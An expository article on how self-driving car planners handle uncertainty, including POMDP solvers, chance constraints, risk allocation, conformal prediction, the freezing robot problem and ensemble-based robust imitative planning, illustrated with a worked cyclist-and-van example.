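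Online solvers avoid most of this work by planning only from the current belief, and only for sampled futures. POMCP, from Silver and Veness, in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs* (2010), builds a tree whose branches are sequences of actions and observations. Each simulation starts by drawing a state from the belief. Within the tree, it picks the action with the best average result so far plus a bonus of

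c √(log N / n)

N is the number of simulations that have reached this point, n is the number that tried this action there, and c is a constant. The bonus makes the search return to actions it has tried less often. When a simulation leaves the tree, a simple default policy finishes it, and the result updates the averages along the path.

Once the real car has acted and observed something, POMCP keeps the matching branch and discards the rest, and the sampled states in that branch become the new belief. The method needs only a simulator, not a table of probabilities, and Silver and Veness prove that it converges to the best policy if its starting belief is correct. With a limited number of samples, though, the belief can run out of states that match what the car observes. To prevent this, they add new samples, for example by perturbing existing ones.

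DESPOT, a solver by Ye and colleagues, samples K scenarios in advance. Each scenario is a starting state and a list of random numbers that determines every later chance event. The tree contains all the actions but only the observations that occur in those scenarios. In the street example with K = 500, this reduces the 660 billion sequences to at most about 3.3 million. Ye and colleagues found that 500 scenarios can be enough for some large problems, and they used the solver to drive a golf cart in real time among pedestrians.

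DESPOT looks for one policy that must cope with all the sampled scenarios together. Planning for each scenario separately and averaging the results would be easier, but each plan would then be made with knowledge of how its own scenario turns out, which is the same kind of optimism as QMDP's. Ye and colleagues point out that an older method that plans this way optimises only an upper bound on the achievable reward. Because a single policy can fit the sampled scenarios too closely, DESPOT also penalises complicated policies.

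Rare scenarios matter most in driving. If a pedestrian runs out in one case in a thousand, the probability that 500 random scenarios contain no such pedestrian is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. The planner would then proceed as if the danger did not exist, even with a perfectly calibrated belief. To avoid this, engineers can sample dangerous events more often and give each of those samples less weight to compensate.

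### People who may be behind the bus

A belief can include road users that no sensor has detected. In a project led by Waymo, Engström, Wei and colleagues (*Resolving uncertainty on the fly*, 2023) simulated a driver approaching a large obstacle, such as a parked bus, at 10 m/s. The driver's model gave a 20% probability that a pedestrian would step out from behind it. The simulated car slowed, gained a clear view after about 3 s, and sped up again. When the car could also move sideways within its lane, it moved left and had a clear view after about 2 s.

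The space behind the obstacle was empty in every run, and the published traces are single examples, so the experiment shows cautious behaviour but does not measure safety. The model also describes human drivers, and Engström and colleagues intended it mainly for simulating and evaluating traffic.

It uses active inference, a framework from neuroscience that scores a plan in two parts. The first measures how well the expected observations match the driver's preferences, such as travelling near the speed limit, braking gently and avoiding conflicts, and the second is a bonus for information, equal to the expected change in the driver's beliefs. The preferences alone made the driver slow down behind the obstacle, and the bonus produced the move to the left.

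A POMDP has no such bonus, because information counts only if it improves a later action. The second look at the cyclist gains about 0.10 bits of information, and an active-inference model would give it the same bonus whether the collision penalty was 500 or 5. With a penalty of 5, the look would have no value in a POMDP, because continuing is clearly best. The bonus may help a planner with a short horizon find useful viewpoints, but it can also reward the car for investigating things that do not matter.

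### Plans that branch

Contingency planning applies the idea to whole trajectories. The planner computes one trajectory for each hypothesis, but all of them begin with the same segment because the car cannot yet tell which hypothesis is true. After that segment, each trajectory can suit its own hypothesis.

At the van, the car is travelling at 15 m/s, 40 m from the cyclist. If the shared part of the plan holds that speed for 1 s, 25 m remain, but stopping takes 26.25 m, so the branch for a cyclist who pulls out is no longer possible. If the car instead slows at 1 m/s² during that second, it reaches 14 m/s and covers 14.5 m, half a metre less. It then needs 14 × 0.5 + 14² / 12 ≈ 23.3 m to stop and has 25.5 m, so both branches remain possible.

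If the shared part covers the whole horizon, the car has a single fixed plan that must be safe in every case, and such a plan tends to be very cautious. If the shared part is too short, the planner relies on information the car may not have by then, as QMDP does.

The ego vehicle can sometimes act to learn another driver's intention sooner. Suppose an oncoming driver at a narrow gap is equally likely to give way or to keep going. While the ego vehicle stands still, both kinds of driver may drive on, so watching reveals nothing. If it edges forward, a driver who means to give way might slow 80% of the time, and one who does not might slow 10% of the time. Seeing the other car slow then raises the probability that its driver will give way from 0.5 to 0.4 / 0.45 ≈ 0.89. A planner can discover this slow approach only if its model lets other drivers react to the ego vehicle, because edging forward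 seems to have no benefit when the forecasts stay the same whatever the ego vehicle does.

### Doubt that would not change the plan

Two systems published in October 2026 apply parts of this approach to large vision-language models, which can interpret unusual scenes but take time to run. SIGMA, the system in Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Matters*, leaves routine driving to onboard software and consults such a model in the cloud (not a remote human) only when the answer is likely to improve the plan. It measures this by the expected planning gain:

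expected planning gain = average of (J_cautious − J_resolved) / J_cautious

J_cautious is the cost of the best plan around obstacles enlarged to allow for position errors. J_resolved is the cost of the best plan in one sampled version of the scene, treated as certain. If every sample leads to nearly the same plan, the gain from asking is close to zero and the car does not ask. Otherwise, it asks if the gain outweighs the costs of the call and the delay, and the answer is expected to arrive before the car reaches the obstacle.

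Chen and colleagues tested SIGMA in CARLA, a driving simulator. On a route with four objects that the onboard detector had not been trained on, SIGMA made two cloud calls and finished in 22.4 s on average. A system that called at fixed intervals made four calls and took 24.1 s, while the onboard software alone took 25.9 s. At a junction with a slow-moving unfamiliar vehicle, SIGMA took 17.3 s and the fixed-interval system 23.4 s, mainly because SIGMA called the cloud at the right moment and overtook the vehicle. The onboard software alone never completed the junction because it treated unknown objects so cautiously that it had no path.

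In further tests at a lower speed, SIGMA was slightly slower than the fixed-interval system when the scene had one unknown object or none, and faster when it had two. Its timing matters most when a scene contains several uncertainties and only some of them affect the route.

Like QMDP, the gain is optimistic because it assumes that asking resolves the doubt completely. For the cyclist, with braking as the cautious plan, the formula gives (20 − 2) / 20 = 0.9, but a look that is right 80% of the time achieves only (20 − 15.2) / 20 = 0.24. The gain is also measured from a cautious plan, so it mostly identifies questions whose answers would let the car go faster. It cannot reveal a danger that the onboard detector confidently misreads. In testing, the detector's confidence cut-off caught 61% of the unfamiliar objects and let the rest pass as familiar.

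### Several explanations at once

The second system, *DriveMind* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026), keeps several explanations of a scene and revises them as the car drives. It starts with four hypotheses in ordinary language, which favour going straight, stopping, slowing down and changing lane. About twice a second, a vision-language model rewrites each hypothesis to fit the new images and scores how well the evidence supports it. The system then multiplies each hypothesis's weight by an exponential function of its score. If one hypothesis dominates, the system resamples the set and replaces near-duplicates. A faster network plans the path about ten times a second, using a weighted average of the hypotheses' internal representations.

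The closed-loop test used Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in CARLA. The comparison system had the same networks but formed a single new interpretation at each update. Tracking several hypotheses raised the driving score, which combines progress with penalties for infractions, from 68.5 to 81.4 out of 100. The share of routes completed successfully rose from 41% to 54%. The car also drove more slowly relative to nearby traffic, which lowered its efficiency score from 135 to 115.

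The gains were largest where the car had to work out what others would do. The driving score rose by 20 points at junctions without traffic lights, and the success rate in tests of giving way rose from 30% to 70%. But at junctions with traffic lights, the success rate fell from 12% to 4%. When Shi and colleagues tried adding the method to other driving models, the results were unstable.

A version with only two hypotheses, going straight and stopping, scored 70.0, barely better than the version with a single interpretation. The four-hypothesis version added slowing down and changing lane, so its advantage may come as much from these middle options as from tracking more explanations. In the cyclist example, too, a planner that could only continue or brake would gain nothing from expecting a second look.

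DriveMind uses the form of a belief update, but Shi and colleagues state that its weights are not calibrated probabilities. It also does not calculate the value of a future observation. Its slower driving therefore comes from what the networks learned to do with a mixture of hypotheses, and, unlike in the cyclist example, an engineer cannot derive it from the weights.

### When waiting ends in a crash

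Human drivers also wait for evidence, sometimes for too long. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) compared an active-inference model with people in driving simulators. In one scenario, an oncoming car suddenly steered into the driver's lane. When the car headed straight at the driver, most people crashed, and the model crashed in 82% of runs. The model's forecasts spread so widely that neither side offered a clear escape, and it delayed a decisive manoeuvre until it was too late. When the model evaluated ten times as many plans, its crash rate fell to 52%.

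Reacting sooner was not always better. Schumann and colleagues removed the mechanism that makes the model accumulate evidence before changing its plan. Without it, the model avoided every crash with a car that turned across its path at a junction without slowing. But when an oncoming car drifted only partly into the lane, the model braked early, stopped, and usually crashed because a stationary car cannot swerve.

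Removing the bonus for information changed little in these scenarios. The simulated driver could do almost nothing to learn the other driver's intentions, because the other car followed the same course whatever the simulated driver did. Schumann and colleagues suggest that in real traffic a driver might honk, flash the headlights or move over in the lane and watch for a response.

### Possibilities outside the model

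A belief covers only the possibilities in its model, and Bayes' rule cannot add new ones. It multiplies each old probability by a measure of how well the observation fits that possibility, so a probability of zero stays at zero. When Engström and colleagues set the probability of a hidden pedestrian to 0%, the simulated car acted optimally for that wrong belief by passing the obstacle at almost full speed and no longer moving left for a better view.

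Including everything that is physically possible has its own drawback. Schumann and colleagues' model normally includes the assumption that other drivers will keep to their lanes and give way when they should. Without this assumption, it avoided nearly all the crashes at the junction but overreacted in ordinary traffic, where almost any nearby car could in theory swerve into its path.

Bayes-adaptive planning deals with part of this problem by treating the unknown model as part of the hidden state. Suppose one in ten cyclists at such vans has pulled out so far. If that figure comes from 10 cyclists, seeing one more pull out raises the estimate from 0.10 to 2/11 ≈ 0.18. If it comes from 100, the estimate rises only to 11/101 ≈ 0.11. For a single immediate choice, the best action is the same in both cases, but a Bayes-adaptive planner also takes into account what it will learn. It can therefore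 value an observation that improves its model of cyclists as well as one that reveals what this cyclist will do.

Including unknown model parameters makes an already intractable problem much larger. If the scene has 1,000 possible states and the model has five unknown parameters with ten candidate values each, the combined problem has 1,000 × 10⁵ = 100 million states. If the software stores counts of past events instead, the number of possible states has no limit. One approximation extends POMCP by drawing a model along with the starting state for each simulation. This makes planning possible for larger problems, but the candidate models still come from a family that engineers chose in advance. If those models only describe cyclists riding on the road, the simulations will not include a bicycle falling from the roof rack of the car ahead.

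## Turning uncertainty into safety margins

A planner that weighs possible futures still needs a limit on how close the car may come to the cyclist. Many planners set a minimum distance that grows with the uncertainty of the forecast, usually within a scheme called model predictive control. At every step, the controller searches for the sequence of commands that minimizes a cost function over the planning horizon, subject to limits on speed, steering and closeness to other road users. The car carries out only the first command and takes new measurements, then the controller solves the problem again.

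This repetition corrects some errors, but Barbosa and Löfberg (2026) argue in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* that it is not enough, because the standard version plans for a single predicted future. Robust control, an older remedy, plans for the worst disturbance within fixed bounds. This tends to make the car very cautious, and the method can't work with a Gaussian forecast, which has no largest possible error.

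### From a probability to a distance

A chance constraint accepts a small, stated risk instead. If ε is the largest acceptable probability of coming too close, the rule is

P(actual gap ≥ required gap) ≥ 1 − ε

Suppose the forecast of the gap is Gaussian, with mean d and standard deviation σ. The gap falls below d − zσ with probability ε, where z is the number of standard deviations that leaves a share ε of a Gaussian in one tail. The rule therefore becomes an ordinary limit on the planned gap:

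d ≥ required gap + zσ

For ε = 5%, z is 1.645. The covariance recursion gives the cyclist's predicted position a spread of 2.6 m at 3 s and 10.1 m at 8 s, so the margins are about 4.3 m and 16.6 m. In two dimensions, σ is the spread in the direction in which the car needs the margin, √(hᵀΣh), where Σ is the covariance matrix and h is an arrow of length 1 in that direction. A car following the cyclist needs the spread along the road, while a car overtaking needs the much smaller spread across it.

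Suppose the cyclist is 40 m ahead, riding at 4 m/s, and the car must stay at least 2 m behind. In 3 s at a steady 15 m/s, the car covers 45 m. The cyclist should then be 52 m from the car's starting point, so the planned gap is 7 m. A planner using certainty equivalence requires a gap of 2 m and one with the 95% margin requires 6.3 m, so over a 3 s horizon both keep the car at full speed. The margin slows the car only when the planned gap is smaller than the gap required with the margin included.

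### Sharing out the risk

A plan with a 5% risk of collision at each moment can have a higher risk overall. Ono and Williams (2008), in *Iterative Risk Allocation*, illustrate the difference with a racing car. One constraint limits the chance of hitting a wall at each instant, and the other limits the chance of hitting one anywhere between start and finish. The second is closer to what an engineer wants, but it is hard to compute because it depends on the errors at all the steps together.

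The usual shortcut is the union bound, or Boole's inequality, which limits the probability of at least one bad event to at most the sum of the separate probabilities. To keep the total risk over thirty steps of 0.1 s below 1%, the planner can allow each step a thirtieth of that, or 0.033%. This raises the multiplier z to 3.40 and the margin at 3 s to about 8.9 m. The car now needs a gap of 10.9 m but would have only 7 m, so it has to brake at about 0.9 m/s² from the start.

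The union bound is almost exact when the errors are independent. Thirty independent risks of 0.033% combine to 0.995%, just under the permitted 1%. But a cyclist who is unexpectedly far back after 2.9 s will almost certainly still be far back after 3 s, so the sum counts much of the same risk repeatedly. In the cyclist's motion model, a car that stayed exactly at its margin for all thirty steps would break the limit only about 0.1% of the time, a tenth of the permitted risk. A multiplier of 2.7 and a margin of about 7.1 m would have been enough to keep the risk within 1%. *Risk-Averse Trajectory Optimization via Sample Average Approximation* (2023) compares its method with a union-bound planner on drone and driving problems, and gives the same reason for that planner's conservatism.

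Equal division also wastes allowed risk on steps where a collision is very unlikely. In the example, the car comes close to the cyclist only near the end. If the planner gives the last five steps 0.2% each and the risk at the other steps is negligible, the margin at 3 s falls from 8.9 m to 7.5 m. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) compares this to dividing a limited resource and credits the idea to Ono and Williams.

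Their algorithm starts by dividing the allowed risk equally among the steps and finding the best plan. It then moves risk from steps where the plan stays clear of its limits to steps where it presses against them, and plans again. They tested it on 237 random problems in which an object had to stay between two boundaries for ten steps, with a total risk limit of 5%. The resulting plans failed 3.8% of the time, using most of the allowed risk. A method based on a single confidence ellipsoid failed less than 0.001% of the time but needed almost four times as much control effort. A sampling method did nearly as well as risk allocation but took 212 s per problem rather than 0.33 s.

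A car avoiding a rectangular obstacle needs to be beyond only one of its four sides, but dividing the allowed risk equally reserves some for all four at every step. That would raise the cyclist's margin from 8.9 m to about 9.8 m. *Trajectory Planning Under Environmental Uncertainty With Finite-Sample Safety Guarantees* avoids this increase by setting the risk for the unused sides to zero, which requires no extra optimisation.

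Barbosa and Löfberg choose the risk shares together with a feedback rule. A rule that corrects more strongly allows a smaller margin but requires more control effort. Optimising both freely is intractable, so their controller picks one of 125 rules computed in advance. In a simulation with one obstacle, the fastest version took 0.35 s per decision on average, compared with 224 s when the software tried every rule in turn. The simulated vehicle moves in steps of 0.1 s, so even 0.35 s is too slow for real-time use. With ten times more weight on risk, the vehicle took a longer path around the obstacle. Its caution therefore depended on the weight an engineer chose, as well as on the uncertainty.

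### A region the car must avoid

Two vehicles can collide at their corners, so a single distance describes their separation only crudely. In *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026) instead construct a two-dimensional region that the centre of the self-driving car must not enter.

They start with an ellipse that contains the other vehicle's centre with probability p. If μ is its predicted position and Σ the covariance, the ellipse consists of the points y with

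(y − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − μ) ≤ β

In two dimensions, β = −2 ln(1 − p), which is 5.99 for p = 95%. The ellipse therefore extends √5.99 ≈ 2.45 standard deviations in each main direction.

Shah and colleagues then account for the vehicles' sizes. They treat both vehicles as rectangles aligned with the same axes, which collide if their centres are less than half their combined length apart in one direction and less than half their combined width apart in the other. The keep-out region is the area covered by a third rectangle, with the vehicles' combined length and combined width, as its centre moves over every point of the ellipse.

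For the cyclist at 3 s, with a spread of 2.6 m along the road and an assumed 0.5 m across it, the ellipse extends 6.4 m along the road and 1.2 m across it. If the car measures 4.5 m by 1.8 m and the bicycle 1.8 m by 0.6 m, the rectangle adds 3.15 m along the road and 1.2 m across it. The car's centre must therefore stay about 9.6 m from the cyclist's predicted position when directly behind it, or 2.4 m when alongside.

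To check a planned position quickly, the software rescales the coordinates so that the ellipse becomes a circle. The rectangle becomes a parallelogram, and the car is outside the region if its distance to the parallelogram is at least √β. This gives the exact shape of the region. An earlier planner used simpler approximations, which were so large that they often left no path when several vehicles were nearby. Using the exact shape makes the optimisation problem harder, with no guarantee of finding the best solution, although Shah and colleagues found it solvable in practice.

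They describe the region as the smallest that keeps the probability of a collision below 1 − p, but it is the smallest that meets a stricter requirement, avoiding a collision for every position in the ellipse. A car at the rear edge of the region would hit the cyclist only if the cyclist were at least 6.4 m behind the predicted position. The probability of that is 0.7%, not 5%. *An analytical safe approximation to joint chance-constrained programming with additive Gaussian noises* (2019) notes that confidence ellipsoids are generally more conservative than the union bound, which fits the very low failure rate in Ono and Williams' comparison.

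In other ways the guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because it applies to only one time step and one other vehicle. With p = 95% and ten steps, the union bound allows a total risk of up to 50% for a single vehicle, although correlated errors should make the actual risk much lower. If the forecast contains several possible manoeuvres, the planner applies the constraint to each, so a turn with a 1% probability gets as large a region as one with a 90% probability.

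The guarantee also depends on the predicted distribution being right. If the true spread is twice the stated one, the "95%" ellipse contains the other vehicle's centre only 53% of the time. Trajectron++'s forecasts were even more overconfident than this with real lidar input. Shah and colleagues therefore enlarged or shrank the covariances in some of their driving tests.

### Tail risk and unknown distributions

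A chance constraint limits how often the gap is too small, regardless of by how much. A 5% chance of coming 10 cm too close counts the same as a 5% chance of a full-speed collision. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) accounts for severity by averaging the worst 5% of outcomes, and a planner can require even this average to meet the minimum gap. For a Gaussian, this raises the multiplier on the standard deviation from 1.64 to 2.06. Shao and colleagues list CVaR and Gaussian safety constraints as the two main ways planners handle epistemic uncertainty.

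Distributionally robust constraints address a different problem, which is that the forecast may not be Gaussian. They require the risk limit to hold for every distribution in a chosen set. If the planner trusts only the mean and variance, the Cantelli inequality gives the multiplier

z = √((1 − ε)/ε)

For ε = 5%, this is √19 ≈ 4.36. The table compares the margins for the cyclist, excluding the required gap and the size of the vehicles.

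| Rule, at 5% for one time step | Multiplier | Margin at 3 s | Margin at 8 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian chance constraint | 1.64 | 4.3 m | 16.6 m |
| Gaussian CVaR | 2.06 | 5.4 m | 20.8 m |
| 95% ellipse, lengthways | 2.45 | 6.4 m | 24.7 m |
| Any distribution with this mean and variance | 4.36 | 11.4 m | 43.9 m |

The robust margin becomes unusable when the allowed risk is very small. If the planner divides a 1% risk among thirty steps, the multiplier is 55 and the margin at 3 s is 143 m. Barbosa and Löfberg consider the Cantelli inequality far too conservative when the disturbances are Gaussian. The robust margin also doesn't protect against errors in the predicted mean or variance. If the predictor doesn't account for the cyclist swinging out around the van, its variance will be too small whichever of these rules the planner uses.

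### Planning on sampled futures

A planner can also sample possible futures from the predictor, without a formula for their distribution, and look for a plan that works in nearly all of them. Like particles, these samples can represent a cyclist who may either wait or swing out.

*Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, June 2026) describes such a planner. Its predictor is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into trajectories step by step. It produces ten joint futures, each containing the movements of up to ten surrounding road users. For each future, the planner calculates how far the car falls short of a safe distance at ten moments in the next 5 s. It then adds a heavy penalty based on the CVaR of these shortfalls, which is their average over the worst 10% of futures. With ten futures, the worst 10% is a single future, so the planner guards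 against the most dangerous one at each moment.

With the new planner, the car avoided collisions and stayed on its route in 96% of 100 closed-loop scenarios from Waymo's motion data, compared with 67% for DIPP, an earlier planner that uses only its best prediction. The car also travelled further with the new planner, 80 m on average against 58 m, mainly because fewer runs ended early. But in 100 scenarios from another dataset, Argoverse 2, the new planner succeeded in 92% and DIPP in 93%, and the car travelled slightly further with DIPP.

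The paper's comparisons suggest that the sampled futures were not the main reason for the improvement on Waymo's data. When Meng and colleagues replaced them with a simple forecast in which every vehicle keeps its speed and rate of turn, the success rate fell only from 96% to 91%, a difference that could be chance with 100 scenarios. When they removed the learned first guess that the planner starts from, the success rate fell to 66%. Using five or twenty samples instead of ten changed the success rate by only one or two points.

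The test also leaves out an important part of driving, because the other vehicles followed their recorded paths and didn't react to the car. Ten samples are even more likely to miss a rare danger than DESPOT's 500 scenarios. If a danger has a 5% probability, all ten samples will miss it about 60% of the time. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that their samples sometimes lack variety and that the method needs to be faster for use in a real car.

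### Margins from past errors

Conformal prediction bases the margin on errors that the predictor has actually made. Suppose engineers have 200 calibration runs that they did not use for training. In each run, they measure the distance between the cyclist's predicted and true positions 3 s ahead, and they sort the 200 errors by size. For an error rate α and n runs, the margin is the error with rank

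k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With n = 200 and α = 5%, this is 201 × 0.95 = 190.95, so the margin is the 191st smallest error.

The reasoning doesn't require a formula for the error distribution. If the next run resembles the earlier ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the combined ranking. The probability that it is no larger than the 191st smallest calibration error is therefore at least 191/201, or just over 95%. This holds even if the predictor is poor, because its larger errors produce a wider margin.

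The method can also avoid the waste of the union bound. Engineers can divide the error at each of the thirty steps by its predicted spread, then record the largest result from each run. One cut-off for these values covers the whole forecast and accounts for any correlation between steps. A total error rate of 1% then requires at least 99 calibration runs, compared with 2,999 if the 1% is divided equally among thirty separate margins.

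Like calibration, the 95% is an average over all kinds of situations. It is also an average over possible calibration sets. For a particular set of 200 runs, the true success rate is usually between about 92% and 98%.

The main assumption is exchangeability, which means the calibration runs and the new run would be equally likely in any order. Neighbouring frames from one run don't satisfy this assumption, so each run supplies only one error. A change of city or season can also violate it.

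The car's own behaviour can also make the calibration runs unrepresentative. Suppose engineers record those runs with a planner that passes cyclists closely. The new margin makes the car hang back, so some cyclists move out around the van sooner. That behaviour was rare in the calibration runs, so the predictor's errors may be larger. Engineers can record new runs with the new planner, but the margin they calculate from those will change the car's behaviour again.

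In 2023, Lindemann and colleagues combined conformal margins with model predictive control and demonstrated the method in the CARLA simulator, at a junction full of pedestrians. Their safety proof assumes that the car's actions do not affect how the pedestrians move.

Adaptive conformal prediction, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, drops the assumption of exchangeability and adjusts the margin during use. After each forecast, the software updates the error rate that it uses to choose the next margin:

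new α = old α + γ × (0.05 − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the true position fell outside the last margin and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. With γ = 0.01, a miss lowers α by 0.0095, which widens the margin, and a success raises it by 0.0005. Nineteen successes cancel one miss, so the share of misses must approach 5% over time. Starting from α = 0.05, the observed miss rate after T forecasts differs from 5% by at most (0.95 + γ)/(γT). After 10,000 forecasts, the difference is at most about one percentage point.

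This result holds for any sequence of events, even if other drivers react to the car, but it guarantees only a long-run average and gives no probability for the next forecast. A long, quiet stretch of road shrinks the margin, so a difficult situation may begin when the margin is at its smallest. If α starts at 0.05, six misses in a row push it below zero, and the margin then becomes infinite. Dixit and colleagues tested an adaptive version in 2023 on a simulated drone avoiding a flying frisbee, which, unlike a driver, does not react to the drone.

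### When no path is left

An infinite safety margin rules out every path, and a large finite one can too. Trautman and Krause named this the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the robot* (2010). Once a crowd is complex enough, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary detours.

In the cyclist example, the 95% ellipse at 8 s and the vehicles' lengths together give a keep-out region that extends about 28 m in front of and behind the predicted position, so the regions around two cyclists less than 56 m apart overlap. On a narrow street with several cyclists, the planner may find no permitted position 8 s ahead, even though a human driver would get through easily.

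Du Toit and Burdick held the predicted spread of each person's position constant at the level of the measurement noise, because the robot will get new measurements and replan before it gets close. With the cyclist's spread fixed at 0.3 m, the 95% margin at 8 s falls from 16.6 m to 0.5 m. This lets the car make progress instead of freezing, but it also removes the caution. It is reasonable only if the car can still stop or steer away when the new measurements arrive.

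Feedback policies make that condition explicit. The planner chooses a rule for responding to what the car will observe. In Shah and colleagues' planner, the car's later commands depend on where each other vehicle is expected to go. If the car measures the cyclist's position and speed again at 2 s, as accurately as it does now, its forecast for 3 s will have a spread of 0.7 m and need a 95% margin of about 1.2 m instead of 4.3 m. But having a permitted plan now does not ensure that one will exist at the next step. Barbosa and Löfberg do not solve this problem, known as recursive feasibility, for their controller.

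Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that reducing uncertainty cannot keep a robot from freezing in a dense crowd. Suppose the robot knows exactly where everyone would walk if it were not there, and a group is approaching shoulder to shoulder across a corridor. The robot still freezes, because there is no gap. Better sensors, smaller covariances and replanning can't help, because none of them gives the robot more information than it already has. In reality the group would probably open up to let the robot through, but a forecast that treats people's movements as independent of the robot's excludes this.

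Trautman's answer is to predict the paths of the robot and the people together. The model starts with a separate forecast for each, then multiplies the probability of every combination of paths by a factor that is small when two paths come close. In the most probable combinations, the robot and the people each give way a little. The robot follows its path from the most probable one.

Trautman, Ma and colleagues (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, tested this in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. In each of 488 completed runs, a robot about as tall as a child had to travel 6 m among ordinary customers. The researchers counted a run as unsafe if an operator had to stop the robot because it was within 1 m of a person and neither was managing to avoid the other.

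| Planner | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|
| Separate forecasts for each person | 63% of 126 |
| Joint forecast, one goal per person | 28% of 89 |
| Joint forecast, several possible goals | 19% of 108 |

The planner with separate forecasts often moved along the walls to avoid the crowd but could not steer precisely enough to do so safely. A fourth planner, which only adjusted its speed along a straight line, was always safe but stopped making progress above about 0.55 people per square metre. Human operators steering the robot remotely were safe in all 85 of their runs. An operator walked near the robot in every test, which may have influenced how people moved, but this was true for all the planners.

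Applying this result directly to cars is risky. The cafeteria robot was slow, and a person who failed to make room for it faced a bump at worst. The joint model also lowers the probability of any future in which two paths meet, and at its strongest setting it gives an actual collision a probability of zero. A car using that model would predict that the cyclist will make room, even if the cyclist has not noticed the car.

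## Policies that plan against disagreeing models

A safety margin accounts for uncertainty about where the cyclist will go. A planner trained on driving data adds uncertainty about whether its training applies to the street ahead. If several networks trained on the same data rate a plan very differently, the planner can treat the disagreement as a reason to choose another plan.

### Scoring one plan with several networks

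*Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas and colleagues, 2020) presents a version of this idea called robust imitative planning, or RIP. Each network in an ensemble learns from recordings of an expert driver to estimate how likely the expert would be to drive any path the car might take over the next few seconds. The logarithm of this likelihood is the network's score for the path. RIP adds a term that rewards ending near the next navigation goal, then searches for the path with the best combined score.

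Because the networks may disagree, the planner needs a rule for combining their scores. The averaging rule picks the path with the highest mean score. The worst-case rule looks only at the lowest score each path receives, and picks the path for which that score is highest. Suppose three networks score two plans:

| Plan | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
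| A | −1 | −1 | −12 | −4.67 | −12 |
| B | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 |

Averaging picks plan A and the worst-case rule picks plan B. A planner with only the first network would also pick A, with no sign that anything was wrong.

A only just wins under averaging because the scores are logarithms. A gap of 11 points means the third network gives plan A a likelihood about 60,000 times lower than the other two do. If the third network's score for A were −14 instead of −12, B would win under averaging as well. If the planner averaged the likelihoods themselves, A would win by 0.245 to 0.007. RIP's averaging rule is therefore already fairly pessimistic, since one very low score can rule out a plan.

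A weakness of the worst-case rule is that one badly trained network alone determines the plan if it gives every path a very low score. Filos and colleagues suggest using the CVaR of the scores as a softer rule in such cases.

### Results on unfamiliar roads

Filos and colleagues built a set of tests called CARNOVEL in the CARLA simulator. Every planner learned from a simulated autopilot's drives in one town, then had to handle roundabouts, hills and oddly angled turns that the town did not contain. The baseline, DIM, uses a single network of the same kind and had almost perfect results on the standard CARLA challenge, where the test scenarios resemble the training ones.

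The researchers ran each route ten times with random starting conditions. A run succeeded only if the car reached its destination without having an accident or breaking the rules of the road. The table gives the success rates with their standard errors.

| Planner | Roundabouts (50 runs) | Hills (40 runs) | Abnormal turns (70 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network (DIM) | 20% ± 9 | 70% ± 11 | 74% ± 11 |
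| RIP, averaging | 38% ± 6 | 97.5% ± 8 | 84% ± 14 |
| RIP, worst case | 42% ± 6 | 87.5% ± 13 | 87% ± 14 |
| Best case | 6% ± 10 | 75% ± 0 | 69% ± 9 |

The two RIP rules roughly doubled the success rate on roundabouts, although both still failed in more than half the runs. The error margins are too wide to show which of the two is better. The best-case rule in the last row, which gives each path the highest score from any network, did worse than the single network on roundabouts and abnormal turns, so the gains did not come simply from having more networks.

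A higher success rate did not always come with fewer infractions. On abnormal turns, averaging completed more runs than the single network but had a higher infraction rate, 7.86 ± 5.70 against 5.56 ± 4.06 in the paper's units. Successful runs contain no infractions by definition, so unless the difference is chance, averaging must have had fewer failed runs but more infractions in them. The worst-case rule had a rate of 4.91 ± 3.60. A low infraction rate does not always indicate good driving either. The planner with the lowest rate on these turns, 3.68, received exact positions from the simulator but completed only 3% of the turns.

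RIP also came closer to human driving in an open-loop test on nuScenes recordings. In Boston, the average distance from the recorded path was 3.64 m for the single network, 3.39 m for averaging and 3.29 m for the worst-case rule.

### From pessimism to caution

Filos and colleagues report success, infractions and distance but not speed, so their results do not show whether RIP slowed the car. Neither rule requires the car to slow down. The scores measure how closely a path resembles the expert's driving, so a slow path scores well only if the expert would have driven slowly there.

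Suppose the shape beside the van is the canopied cargo bicycle that the training data lacked. Three networks score three plans:

| Plan | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass at 15 m/s | −2 | −3 | −9 | −9 |
| Pass at 8 m/s | −5 | −6 | −6 | −6 |
| Stop behind the van | −11 | −10 | −12 | −12 |

The worst-case rule picks the slow pass. But if the expert in the recordings rarely slowed for parked vans, all three networks might score the slow pass at −10. The rule would then pick the fast pass, even though the networks disagree about it. In a scene unlike anything in the recordings, the networks may score stopping as low as going, so the rule could pick either.

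The goal term can make stopping even less attractive. It is a bell-shaped curve around the goal, with a tolerance that engineers choose. With a tolerance of 5 m, a plan that ends 20 m short of the goal scores 20² / (2 × 5²) = 8 points lower than one that reaches it. Every network's score includes this loss, regardless of what the networks disagree about.

The planner also needs a cautious plan among its options. Filos and colleagues tried restricting the search to 64 typical paths from the expert's drives. This made planning about 20 times faster and worked as well as the full search in familiar scenes, but it was not useful in unfamiliar ones. If no stored path takes a roundabout slowly enough, neither rule can select a path that does.

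### Building speed into the penalty

Caution follows more directly if the planner's score includes the consequences of a crash. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017) did this for small vehicles that had to learn by crashing. They used reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns from the rewards or penalties that follow, and wanted the unavoidable early crashes to happen at low speed.

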